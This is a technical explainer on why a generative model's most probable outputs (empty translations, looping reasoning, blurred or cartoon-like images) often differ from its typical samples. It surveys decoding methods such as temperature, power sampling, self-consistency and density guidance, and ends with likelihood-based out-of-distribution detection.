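A second explanation is that probability is spread over many good answers, so none has much of it. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammar correction, where a sentence usually has only a few acceptable corrections. Bad modes and harm from wide beams appeared in translation but not in grammar correction.

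The effect of sentence length also fits this explanation. Yoshida and colleagues found that the mode of a Chinese-to-English translation model was empty for 57.7% of sentences, and more often for longer ones. The average probability of the empty text fell slightly as sentences got longer, from about 10 to 9 in 100,000, but the probability of each good translation fell much faster because longer sentences have many more possible translations.

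When entropy is high, every good answer can be so improbable that rare bad examples in the training data make a bad answer the most probable one, even if the model makes no errors. Suppose that one reference translation in 1,000 is empty, whatever the source sentence, and that for a particular sentence every good translation has a probability below 1 in 10,000. A model that learned this data perfectly would give the empty text a probability of 1 in 1,000, more than ten times that of any good translation. The most probable output would then be empty, even though 999 samples in 1,000 would be good.

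The empty text can be more probable than any good translation even when good translations don't vary much. Fourteen independent choices between two equally likely wordings, such as "big" and "large", produce 16,384 translations, each with a probability below 1 in 16,000. Even ten such choices produce 1,024 translations, just enough to make each one less probable than the empty text.

Yoshida and colleagues give the general condition. Let a fraction ε of the examples be bad, divided equally among M bad outputs, and let the rest be divided equally among N good ones. Each bad output has a probability of ε/M and each good one (1 − ε)/N, so the bad outputs are more probable when

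ε > M / (N + M)

If there are 10 equally likely bad outputs and 20 equally likely good ones, a bad output is the most probable only when more than a third of the examples are bad. If there are instead 2^100 equally likely good outputs, which is a plausible number of ways to write a scientific abstract, about 8 bad examples in 10^30 are enough.

Real training data contains such examples. *Making the Most of your Model* examined Europarl, a widely used collection of translated European Parliament proceedings, and found that about 0.39% (1 in 256) of its 1.9 million German texts have an empty English translation. At that rate, the most probable translation of a sentence with more than eight binary choices of wording would, on average, be empty. Developers can filter out empty translations, but truncated ones are harder to detect. For example, one German text in Europarl that means "And the lyrics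 continue:" has the English translation "And".

*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of bad data by adding training examples in which the "translation" was a copy of the source. When these made up 10% of the data, every search method except greedy decoding lost more than half of its accuracy. Without added copies, an English-to-French system copied its input 2.6% of the time with greedy decoding and 3.5% of the time with a beam size of 20. Similarly, Alpaca's "no output" tag appears in only 28 of the 52,000 training examples, about 1 in 1,900, but was the most probable output for nearly 1 prompt in 20.

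The three explanations are compatible. The mode can be empty only if good answers split their probability among many wordings and the empty text gets a little probability from bad data, imperfect learning or both. Comparing how often samples are empty with how often training examples are can help distinguish bad data from imperfect learning. The story model's training stories had endings, so the two rates don't match, which suggests imperfect learning. For a translation model trained on unfiltered Europarl data, the rates might match and the mode could still be empty for most long sentences.

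### Searching only among acceptable texts

If a few bad texts are only slightly more probable than good ones, excluding the bad ones should help. Yoshida and colleagues therefore proposed searching for the most probable text that has a chosen property, such as a particular length. But if Eikema and Aziz were right that the mode has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary, the most probable text after the empty one might also be bad.

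For translation and stories, this mostly didn't happen. One Chinese headline reports that bombs at tourist sites in Thailand killed four people. Its most probable translation was empty, with a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The most probable translation with exactly 12 tokens was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", with a probability of about 1 in 15,000. For eight of ten randomly selected longer sentences whose most probable translation was also empty, the most probable 12-token translation was grammatical, though 12 tokens were too few for the full meaning. All 30 randomly selected story endings of fixed length were grammatical and relevant.

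Fixing the text's length works better than setting a minimum length, which Stahlberg and Byrne did first, because a minimum still lets the search choose the shortest text allowed. But fixing the length makes the search much slower, because the program can no longer use the empty text's probability as a threshold. Pachet and Roy prove that the problem remains NP-hard when the length is fixed. Yoshida and colleagues searched only for texts of up to 12 tokens.

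LLaMA also had problems other than length. When *Making the Most of your Model* blocked the empty response, 17.2% of the new modes were a single fragment of LaTeX, a language for formatting documents. Adding a rule against each bad response would soon become unmanageable, and some rules would do harm. For example, a ban on repeating the prompt would prevent a model from proofreading.

For longer texts and broader properties, Yoshida and colleagues used beam search with a classifier that estimates the probability that an unfinished text will have the desired property once it is finished. The search adds the logarithm of this probability to the log-probability of the unfinished text. This is the same sum, log p(x) + log p(c|x), used to find the most probable member of a category.

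They tested this on translations with the same length as the human reference, using a beam size of 5. The guided search found a more probable translation than ordinary beam search for 62.5% of sentences and a less probable one for 26.4%. Its translations scored 63.9 on BLEURT, a learned measure of quality, compared with 59.9 for ordinary beam search. So once the search excluded translations of the wrong length, it could find ones that were both more probable and better.

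The team then applied the method to LLaMA without training it to follow instructions. They used a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, to label LLaMA's responses as acceptable or not, and trained the classifier on these labels. On 248 new prompts, human raters preferred the guided responses 55.0% of the time and those from ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. The guided responses also scored higher under the reward model when ordinary beam search produced some text, so the improvement did not come only from avoiding empty responses.

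This evidence for the remedy is weaker than the translation results. The reward model scored overall quality, so the classifier may have improved the responses in ways unrelated to removing degenerate ones. The raters also compared the method only with ordinary beam search, which performs badly on such prompts, and not with sampling.

Even a perfect search among acceptable texts can return an unrepresentative one. *Making the Most of your Model* gives the example of four-word sentences such as "Joe eats delicious toast", where each position has one common word with a probability of 10% and 90 rare words with a probability of 1% each. The most probable sentence uses all four common words and comes up once in 10,000 samples, while 66% of samples contain only rare words. This sentence is acceptable, so no filter for degenerate text would exclude it, but a reader who saw only that sentence would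 see none of the rare words that most samples consist of.

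## When does favouring more probable text improve it?

Searching for the most probable text often returns something useless, but sampling with no adjustment occasionally picks unsuitable tokens. Most text generators therefore sample at random but give extra weight to the more probable tokens.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues measured how the quality of text changes with its probability. They selected 100 continuations of short passages, from very improbable to very probable, and asked 146 crowdworkers to rate them on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern the team called the *likelihood trap*. For a passage about a company's phone menu, a continuation with a log-probability of −229 was gibberish, one with −86 was reasonable, and one with −23 mostly repeated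 the passage.

Fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples had a log-probability above the turning point, so ordinary sampling rarely produces such texts, whereas a search for high probability leads directly to them. The team also tested a sampler that favoured probable texts but rejected everything above the turning point. It still did worse than methods that adjust one token at a time. The exact position of the turning point is uncertain because each average covered only five texts.

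### Temperature and the power distribution

The usual way to favour probable text is to lower the *temperature*, written τ. At each step, the program raises every token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31.

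The *power distribution* does the same to whole texts:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

The sum is over all possible texts x′. When α = 1, the distribution is unchanged, and as α grows, the mode becomes more probable.

For the three-in-four coin, setting α = 4 has the same effect as switching to a coin that lands heads 81 times in 82. The probability of getting all heads in 16 tosses rises from 1% to 82%. But in 1,000 tosses, the probability of all heads is still only about five in a million, and a typical sequence has about 988 heads. A power distribution over long outputs therefore has its own typical set, between the original one and the mode.

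Sharpening each coin toss is the same as sharpening the whole run because the tosses are independent, but the two differ in text, where each word depends on the ones before it. The earlier model starts with "The" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. If "The" has five equally likely continuations, those five texts have a probability of 0.12 each. If "No" has two, they might have probabilities of 0.36 and 0.04. A temperature of 0.5 raises the share of texts starting with "The" to 69%. In the power distribution with α = 2, the squared probabilities of the whole texts add up to 0.072 for "The" and 0.131 for "No", so 65% of texts start with "No".

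Lowering the temperature favours more probable next tokens regardless of what follows them. The power distribution favours a token that leads to a few very probable texts over one that leads to many improbable ones. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality* proves that for some models no choice of temperatures reproduces the power distribution, even if the temperature can change at each step.

### Does power sampling improve reasoning?

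Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, argued that this preference should help with reasoning, where an attractive first step can lead to a dead end. Sampling exactly from the power distribution is impractical because the sum covers every possible text, so they used an approximate method, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature. It then picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

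min(1, [p(new)^α · q(old|new)] / [p(old)^α · q(new|old)])

where q is the probability of proposing one version when starting from the other. The program does this ten times before moving on to the next block. With enough repetitions, the accepted texts would follow the power distribution.

Karan and Du tested the method with α = 4 on three small models. They compared it with ordinary sampling, sampling at a temperature of 0.25, and versions of the models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

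| Model | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary sampling came from lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation. Power sampling added 3 to 8 points more but generated almost nine times as many tokens. On the programming test HumanEval, it scored 6 to 15 points higher than low-temperature sampling and also outscored all three models trained by reinforcement learning.

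Later tests found smaller benefits. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that power sampling raised accuracy on the same mathematics problems by 2.4 to 3.5 points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), it brought no consistent gain. The share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

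The same team found that less probable tokens can matter more. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised a base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The team then let the base model write the text, but used the trained model's top choice wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, so most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from overriding the base model's preferences.

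In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) question whether existing methods sample from the power distribution. They found that the methods mostly keep the most probable candidates and that changing α has little effect. A much simpler procedure generates 16 texts at once and, every 64 tokens, replaces them with copies of the four most probable. With Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 70.0% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 70.6% for a faster power sampler called Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

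Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution directly. An instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4%, up from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling. But the base model's answers became far too short, because every extra token lowers a text's total probability. The approximate samplers had avoided this problem only because they didn't reach their target distribution, much as beam search translates well only because it usually fails to find the most probable translation.

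### Comparing across questions and within one

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, give a formula for when sharpening helps. For any property f of a text, such as being correct (1) or wrong (0),

d/dα (average of f) = covariance of f and log p(x)

where the average and the covariance are over samples from p_α for a single prompt. A small increase in α therefore raises accuracy on a question only if the correct responses to that question tend to be more probable than the wrong ones.

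Zenn and Geiping tested 14 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, the largest with about eight billion parameters. Seven were base models and seven were versions trained further, for example to follow instructions.

The six benchmarks covered mathematics (MATH500), science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), medicine (MedQA), programming (HumanEval) and following formatting instructions (IFEval). The eight decoding methods were low temperature, top-k sampling, nucleus sampling, a cutoff that drops tokens below a fixed probability, beam search, picking the most probable of N samples, and two power samplers. Zenn and Geiping then compared probability with correctness at four levels.

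Across the questions in a benchmark, more probable responses tended to be correct more often. The main exception was IFEval, where base models' more probable responses were correct less often. The relationship was strongest on MATH500 and tended to be stronger where accuracy was higher. It depended mainly on the benchmark and the type of model, and hardly at all on the decoding method.

Changing a method's settings almost always changed how probable its responses were, but when probability rose, accuracy was about as likely to fall as to rise. Comparisons between methods also showed no consistent relationship between probability and accuracy. Even with its best setting, no method reliably beat sampling at a temperature of 0.25 across the benchmarks. The power samplers reliably found more probable responses, but these were not always more accurate.

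The last comparison was among 32 responses to each question. The correlation between probability and correctness was positive for some questions and negative for others, and averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500. By the covariance formula, sharpening should help on MATH500 and do little on average elsewhere. This fits the mixed results for power sampling.

Probability can predict correctness across questions but not within one. Suppose responses to an easy question have log-probabilities around −20 and are right 90% of the time, while responses to a hard one are around −60 and are right 30% of the time. Suppose also that within each question, probability is unrelated to correctness. Someone double-checking answers should start with the improbable ones, since most of those come from the hard question. But picking the most probable response to the hard question still gives a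 right answer only 30% of the time.

Zenn and Geiping limited responses to 3,072 tokens and mostly switched off the models' extended reasoning, so their results may not apply to the largest current models or to much longer reasoning.

### Adding up the probability of an answer

The most probable text can give a wrong answer because the right answer's probability is divided among many texts. Suppose a model has to work out how many eggs are left when a shop has six boxes of 12 and five eggs break. It has three ways of writing a correct solution, each with a probability of 0.2, and all three end in 67. One wrong solution, which leaves out the broken eggs, ends in 72 and has a probability of 0.3. Ten other wrong solutions, each with a different answer, have a probability of 0.01 each.

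The most probable text is the wrong solution ending in 72, but solutions ending in 67 have a total probability of 0.6, twice that of solutions ending in 72. *Self-consistency* uses these totals by sampling many solutions, extracting the final answer from each, and returning the most common answer. With 100 samples, 67 would win more than 99% of the time.

Power sampling can make this vote choose the wrong answer. With α = 4, the three correct solutions have a combined weight of 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048, while the wrong one has a weight of 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. About 63% of samples then give the wrong answer, 72, so taking more samples makes the vote more likely to choose 72.

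Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that this happens in practice. They tested three models on three benchmarks, replacing ordinary samples with power samples before an eight-way vote. Accuracy fell in seven of the nine cases, by up to 18.5 points. In a setting they examined closely, power sampling raised the total probability of correct solutions, but it raised the probability of the strongest wrong answer even more.

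They also point out that the same α changes the distribution of responses far more for some questions than for others. For α slightly above 1, the KL divergence from the original distribution is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of log p(x). If responses to one question vary widely in log-probability, an α that barely affects another question can concentrate nearly all the probability on a few texts.

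*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) proposes adding up the probability of each answer first, then sharpening the totals. In the egg example, raising the totals of 0.6 and 0.3 to the fourth power gives the answer 67 about 94% of the probability. Self-consistency is the limiting case, in which the answer with the largest total is always chosen.

Voting also works best when each response gets one vote. Zenn and Geiping found that weighting votes by probability usually lowered accuracy for low-temperature samples, as one would expect if probability is a poor guide to which response to a question is right. But no form of voting helps when the model's most common answer is wrong.

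Two translations or summaries are rarely identical, so counting matches doesn't work for them. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Eikema and Aziz proposed for translation, replaces the count with a measure of similarity u. From a set of candidates, it chooses the y that maximises

(1/N) · Σ u(y, yᵢ)

where y₁ to y_N are samples from the model. If u is 1 for texts with the same final answer and 0 otherwise, this is self-consistency. If u is 1 only for identical texts, the method looks for the mode. With a measure that gives partial credit for shared words or meaning, an empty translation scores badly even if it is the most probable text, because it has nothing in common with the other samples.

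The result depends on the similarity measure and on the candidates. For Gaussian noise images, the image with the smallest average squared distance from the samples is the plain grey square. If the candidates are themselves samples, the result is a noise image.

### Locally typical sampling

*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) applies the idea of a typical set to single tokens. At each step, the program computes the entropy of the next token and keeps only the tokens whose negative log-probability is within a chosen distance of that entropy. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.3 and 70 others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 5.17 bits, and the negative log-probability is 1.74 bits for the most probable token and 6.64 bits for each of the others. If the program keeps only tokens within 2 bits of the entropy, it drops the most probable token, which nucleus sampling would always keep.

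A text can be in the ordinary typical set even if half of it is very predictable and the other half very surprising, because the two halves average out. Checking every token rules this out. According to *Exploring Sampling Techniques for Generating Melodies with a Transformer Language Model* (2023), the method's developers found that it produced fewer repetitive texts than nucleus sampling, and that people liked the results at least as much.

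Despite its name, the method can miss the typical set. For the three-in-four coin, the entropy is 0.81 bits, and a head scores 0.42 bits and a tail 2 bits. With a range of 1 bit around the entropy, the program drops tails at every toss and always produces the mode, which is all heads.

### Why reasoning models loop

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and favouring probable tokens can trap them in loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several open models on AIME problems and counted a response as looping if some 30-word sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses and one with 32 billion in 37%. Loops became rarer as the temperature rose.

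Errors in the learned model seem to be an important cause of looping. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop as often as the original, but OpenThinker3-1.5B, a smaller model that learned from QwQ-32B's outputs, looped in 30% of its greedy responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B.

Pipis and colleagues explain how such errors can arise. Suppose the larger model takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The smaller model learns how often to restate facts but does not learn which of five possible next steps is correct, so it splits the remaining 70% evenly, giving each step 14%. Restating, at 30%, is then the most probable option, and greedy decoding chooses it every time the situation recurs.

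A higher temperature lets the smaller model escape loops, but it doesn't help it identify the correct step. The smaller model's responses remained longer than the larger model's even at temperatures where loops had largely disappeared. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops.

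### Preference training can narrow the output

Training can also sharpen a model's distribution before anyone chooses a decoding method. Developers commonly train models on people's judgements of which responses are better, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that these judgements favour familiar text. They examined 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had scored as equally correct. The response that raters found more helpful tended to be the one with the higher probability per token under a base model.

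Suppose the reward used in training is r(x) + b · log p(x), where r(x) is a response's real quality, p is the base model and b is the strength of the bias. Training typically maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The best possible result is proportional to p(x) · e^(reward/β), which works out as

p(x)^(1 + b/β) · e^(r(x)/β)

Among equally good responses, this is a power distribution with α = 1 + b/β. If b equals β, a joke that was twice as probable as an equally good one becomes four times as probable after training. Ordinary sampling from the trained model therefore already favours the base model's most probable responses. The measurements support a positive b, but they used probability per token, so they don't give the value of α for whole responses.

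The proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several responses with their probabilities instead of one response. The most probable reply to a request for one joke may be a stock joke, but for five jokes it is a list of different ones. In creative writing, verbalized sampling increased a measure of diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly.

The benefit of verbalized sampling may not come from stating the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for many answers, though the original experiments had found an advantage over plain lists. Further training does not always narrow the output either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on example responses can produce output that is less or more varied than the examples, depending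 on the model and the data.

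## What do the most probable images look like?

An image model's outputs all have the same number of pixels, so it can't return an empty one, but it can return an image with almost nothing in it. Searches for highly probable images have found blank frames, blurs and flat drawings that resemble cartoons, even in models trained only on photographs.

Exact search, which finds the most probable translation, is impractical for images because there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers therefore start from noise and follow the gradient of the log-density, which diffusion models already use to generate images.

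### Tracking an image's density

At every noise level, a diffusion model's network estimates the gradient of log p(x), where p is the distribution of images with that much noise. In the simplest kind of diffusion, which adds noise without dimming the image, a sampler that reduces the variance of the noise by a small amount Δ takes this step:

new x = x + Δ · (gradient of log p(x)) + √Δ · noise

The probability-flow ODE, the deterministic counterpart of this process, takes half the step and adds no noise:

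new x = x + ½Δ · (gradient of log p(x))

Adding up the change in volume along this path gives the image's log-density, which rises wherever the volume shrinks. Measuring that change requires the derivatives of the gradient, which take roughly twice as much computation as the gradient itself.

*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) derives a formula that also tracks log-density along the noisy path. It needs no gradients beyond those the sampler has already computed. If the network is imperfect, the formula's estimate is too high on average, whereas the ELBO is too low, so the average error of each is at most the average gap between them. On 512 images from each of two models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the new estimates correlated above 0.99 with those from the deterministic path.

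### A sampler that seeks high density

Other researchers had suggested that guidance (a way of steering diffusion models, covered later) improves images by avoiding improbable ones. Karczewski and colleagues asked what would happen if a sampler aimed for the most probable images instead.

A partly noisy image could have come from many clean ones. An ordinary sampler picks one at random, but the team derived an equation for finding the most probable one. The equation follows the peak of the distribution as the noise decreases, moving the image in the usual denoising direction and adding a correction for the peak's changing shape.

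The correction depends on second and third derivatives. For CIFAR-10 images, each step would take at least 6,000 times as much computation as the gradient, and for images of 256 by 256 pixels about 400,000 times as much. The equation can also fail, because the highest peak sometimes jumps as the noise decreases, leaving no smooth path to follow.

For Gaussian data the correction is zero, so the team's practical sampler leaves it out:

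new x = x + Δ · (gradient of log p(x))

This rule is the ordinary step without the added noise. The program generates normally until it reaches a chosen noise level, then switches to it.

The table compares the average negative log-density of ordinary samples with that of the new sampler's output at the tested setting that gave the highest density. The units are bits per colour value, and lower numbers mean more probable images.

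| Training images | Ordinary samples | High-density sampler |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.44 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces (FFHQ), 256 by 256 pixels | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 by 256 pixels | 0.77 | −1.15 |

The values can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. A face image has 196,608 colour values, so a difference of 5.02 bits per value means the high-density images have about 10^297,000 times the density of ordinary samples.

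The images depended on the noise level at which the program switched. A high level tended to give blank images, a moderate level gave cartoon-like drawings, and a low level gave blurs. None of the training collections contained cartoons. The team also computed the averages of many possible photographs, and these looked different from the drawings, so the drawings were not averages. Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, also produced cartoon-like or blurry images with this sampler, even when the prompt began with "A photo of".

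The method probably doesn't find the most probable image. On faces, it found denser images when it switched at a lower noise level, whereas an exact search should usually do better from a higher level, where the noisy image restricts it less. The experiment still shows that some unrealistic images are far more probable than any ordinary sample.

In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) found a similar pattern with a network that computes log-density directly. They started from existing images and took 1,000 steps in the direction of higher log-density. The images generally became smoother, with some visible artefacts. When they started from images that were already highly probable, the search failed to find more probable ones.

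### Why do smooth images have high likelihood?

Karczewski and colleagues blurred 192 face photographs at six strengths. Blurring always raised an image's likelihood under the model, and stronger blurring raised it more. They then compressed all 1,344 images, including the originals, as lossless PNG files and used file size to measure how much information each image contained. Images with less information tended to have a higher log-density under the model, with a correlation of 97%.

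Six-sevenths of those images were artificially blurred, which must account for some of the correlation. In a later experiment on a different model's own outputs, the same team found a correlation of at most 84%. Complexity therefore explains much, but not all, of the variation in likelihood.

The link with file size follows from how compression works. An ideal code uses −log₂ p(x) bits for an image of probability p(x), so a probable image has a short code. Each pixel in a clear sky takes few bits to specify because it is nearly the same as its neighbours. A pixel in gravel takes more because it is much harder to predict from its neighbours.

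Suppose a pixel of sky takes 1 bit to encode on average and a pixel of gravel takes 6. A 32-by-32-pixel patch then takes 1,024 bits if it shows sky and 6,144 if it shows gravel, so a particular patch of sky is about 10^1,541 times more probable than a particular patch of gravel. But there are about 10^1,541 times as many gravel patches. A sampler can therefore produce sky and gravel equally often, while a search for the most probable patch always returns sky.

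People see most of these gravel patches as equally good pictures of gravel. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) builds this into its model of a texture:

p(x) = exp(−λ · f(x)) / Z

Here f(x) is a list of statistics of the image, λ gives each statistic a weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Images with the same statistics have the same density, however much their pixels differ, so the probability of "gravel" is spread over all the images that have gravel's statistics.

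Real photographs also vary enormously in likelihood. Guth and colleagues computed the log-density of 50,000 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, and the most probable had about 10^14,000 times the density of the least probable. The most probable photographs showed small objects on blank backgrounds, often white, and the least probable had fine texture throughout. A uniform grey image had a higher density than any of the example photographs they showed. Changing a photograph's brightness had little effect on its likelihood, but raising its contrast lowered it.

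This spread in log-density is far wider than it would be if pixels were independent, because a photograph's subject affects all its pixels at once. With independent pixels, the log-densities would cluster tightly around their average. An ordinary photograph, such as one of a bird against a white sky, can therefore be among the most probable images in a collection.

Sound models also assign higher probability to predictable outputs. WaveNet generates audio one amplitude value at a time, with tens of thousands of values for each second of sound. Greedy decoding from WaveNet produces complete silence, even when the model is given a text to read aloud. Consonants such as "s" and "f" are essentially noise, in which each value is about as likely to be above zero as below it. The most probable next value is close to zero, and once the recording is silent, more silence becomes very predictable.

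Lowering the temperature causes a milder version of this problem. If a hiss were Gaussian noise, a temperature of 0.25 would halve its amplitude. In practice, the sounds "s", "f" and "sh" are muffled when the temperature is too low.

### Is the model wrong about blurs?

A perfect model would give a real photograph of gravel a lower density than one of sky because gravel has many more possible textures. This doesn't fully explain why the learned model gives cartoons and heavily blurred faces high density. A perfect model of a collection containing only sharp photographs would give such images almost no density. Their high density suggests that the learned model has extended a true pattern, that smooth regions raise an image's density, to images unlike any in the data.

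Ordinary training does very little to correct such an error. Suppose a model gives blurs a total probability of one in a trillion. Moving that probability to real photographs would raise their average log-likelihood by only about a trillionth of a nat. But if the blurs occupy a small enough volume, the model can still give them a higher probability density than any other image.

Guth and colleagues tested how much the learned densities depend on which images a network is trained on. They trained two networks on separate halves of a collection, and with 100,000 images each, the networks gave nearly the same log-density to every image tested. The broad ordering of photographs therefore isn't specific to one training run. But both networks could share the same bias, and their densities for the most probable images matched only with more training data. The comparison also used photographs from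 the two halves, so it doesn't show whether the densities would match for cartoons or blurs.

### Controlling detail

If extreme density removes nearly all detail, a modest change should remove only some. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025), in *Devil is in the Details*, developed a method called density guidance, which steers an image towards a chosen log-density. The user picks a quantile q of the model's usual range, so q = 0.99 asks for an image denser than about 99% of samples. The program then multiplies the gradient in each deterministic step by

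1 + √(2d) · z_q / ‖σ · (gradient of log p(x))‖²

where d is the number of dimensions, σ is the noise level, the double bars denote length, and z_q is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a Gaussian reaches quantile q. For q = 0.99, z_q is 2.33.

At high noise levels the denominator is about d, so the multiplier is about 1.06 for an image with 3,072 colour values. The earlier high-density sampler doubles the deterministic step, which corresponds to a multiplier of 2. Under the same formula, that would mean aiming 39 standard deviations above the average, so it is not surprising that the results look nothing like ordinary samples.

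Within the usual range of probability density, higher-density images were smoother and lower-density ones had more texture, while the subject and composition stayed largely the same. Far below that range, images broke down, and far above it they became sketches or blurs. The method needs no extra computation, because the sampler already computes the gradient. It can also add random variation while still controlling the density. Noise added early changes the overall composition, and noise added late changes only fine detail.

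The usual range of log-likelihood depends on an image's subject. Karczewski and colleagues found clearly different distributions for images of foxes and whistles. A single target density for all images would affect some subjects much more than others, so the method instead aims for a position within the subject's usual range.

A simpler way to reduce detail is to multiply every value in the starting noise by a number below 1. This moves the starting point towards the centre of the Gaussian, where probability density is highest. In the team's tests, a small move towards the centre also raised the density of the finished image for 97% of starting points in a CIFAR-10 model and for all those tested in a larger model called EDM2. But the team constructed a case where it lowers the density.

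### The centre of the latent space

An image generator turns random numbers, called its *latent* input, into an image. Setting all these numbers to zero in a face generator usually produces an ordinary-looking face. An argument about AI safety, discussed later, relies on this result. Because zero is the most probable latent input, the result might seem to contradict the finding that the most probable images are blank or blurred.

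But the most probable input to a normalizing flow does not necessarily produce the most probable image, because the flow squeezes space more in some places than in others. In a flow with 3,072 dimensions, for example, the log-density of the noise is 1,536 nats higher at zero than at a typical input. Suppose the generator squeezes every dimension twice as much around some typical input as around zero. This adds 3,072 × ln 2, or 2,129 nats, to the log-density of the image there. That image is then 593 nats more probable than the zero-input face. One would expect strong squeezing around smooth images, where changes in the input hardly alter the pixels.

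A generative adversarial network has no density over images, so the face it produces from a zero input cannot be its most probable image. The face shows only that the network still draws one from an input it practically never receives in training. This is plausible because zero, the centre of the Gaussian that inputs are drawn from, is closer to typical inputs than they are to one another, and the network's output changes gradually with its input.

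In some flows, however, a zero input does give the most probable image. Kingma and Dhariwal (2018), in *Glow*, trained a flow on celebrity photographs using layers that change volume by the same amount for every image, so the most probable input gives the most probable image. Their displayed samples range from a temperature of 0, which sets the input to zero, to 1, which leaves the noise unchanged. The most probable image under a model can therefore be a face.

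An image of a face can still be unrepresentative if it lacks the detail that samples have. *Entropy-Informed Weighting Channel Normalizing Flow for Deep Generative Models* (2024) scaled down the inputs of another flow trained on celebrity faces. Images stayed realistic when the inputs were at least 0.8 times their usual size, but below that the hair and background gradually disappeared.

Lowering the temperature somewhat can still improve a flow's images. Kingma and Dhariwal chose a temperature of 0.7 because images at 1 were noisy. The noise may have arisen because the model overestimated the variety of the data. *Full-Glow* (2020) judged images of street scenes by how well a separate program could recognise their contents, and found that a temperature of about 0.8 worked best.

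For the celebrity model, multiplying the noise by 0.7 is equivalent to sampling from a power distribution with α of about 2. Typical inputs then lie about 310 units from the centre, far inside the thin shell at 443 units where ordinary inputs fall. The unmodified model would therefore practically never produce the best-looking images, but they are also far from its mode.

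## Why do generative models give high likelihood to inputs unlike their training data?

A search for highly probable images can find blank frames and blurs, but generative models also give surprisingly high likelihood to some ordinary images from datasets they weren't trained on. Researchers call such images *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs.

This was surprising because likelihood had seemed a natural safety check. A classifier can be confidently wrong about an input unlike its training data, so in 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density model to the same data and rejecting any input to which that model gives a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested modern models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found that these models gave some unrelated images higher likelihoods than the training images.

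### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a small version of Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and then scored images from SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They also trained one on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and scored images from MNIST (handwritten digits). The table gives the average negative log-density on images held out of training, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

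| Model trained on | Scored on | Bits per pixel or colour value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The CIFAR-10 model scores images of house numbers 1.075 bits per value better than new photographs of animals and vehicles. An image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which means the model assigns the house numbers a density about 10^994 times higher.

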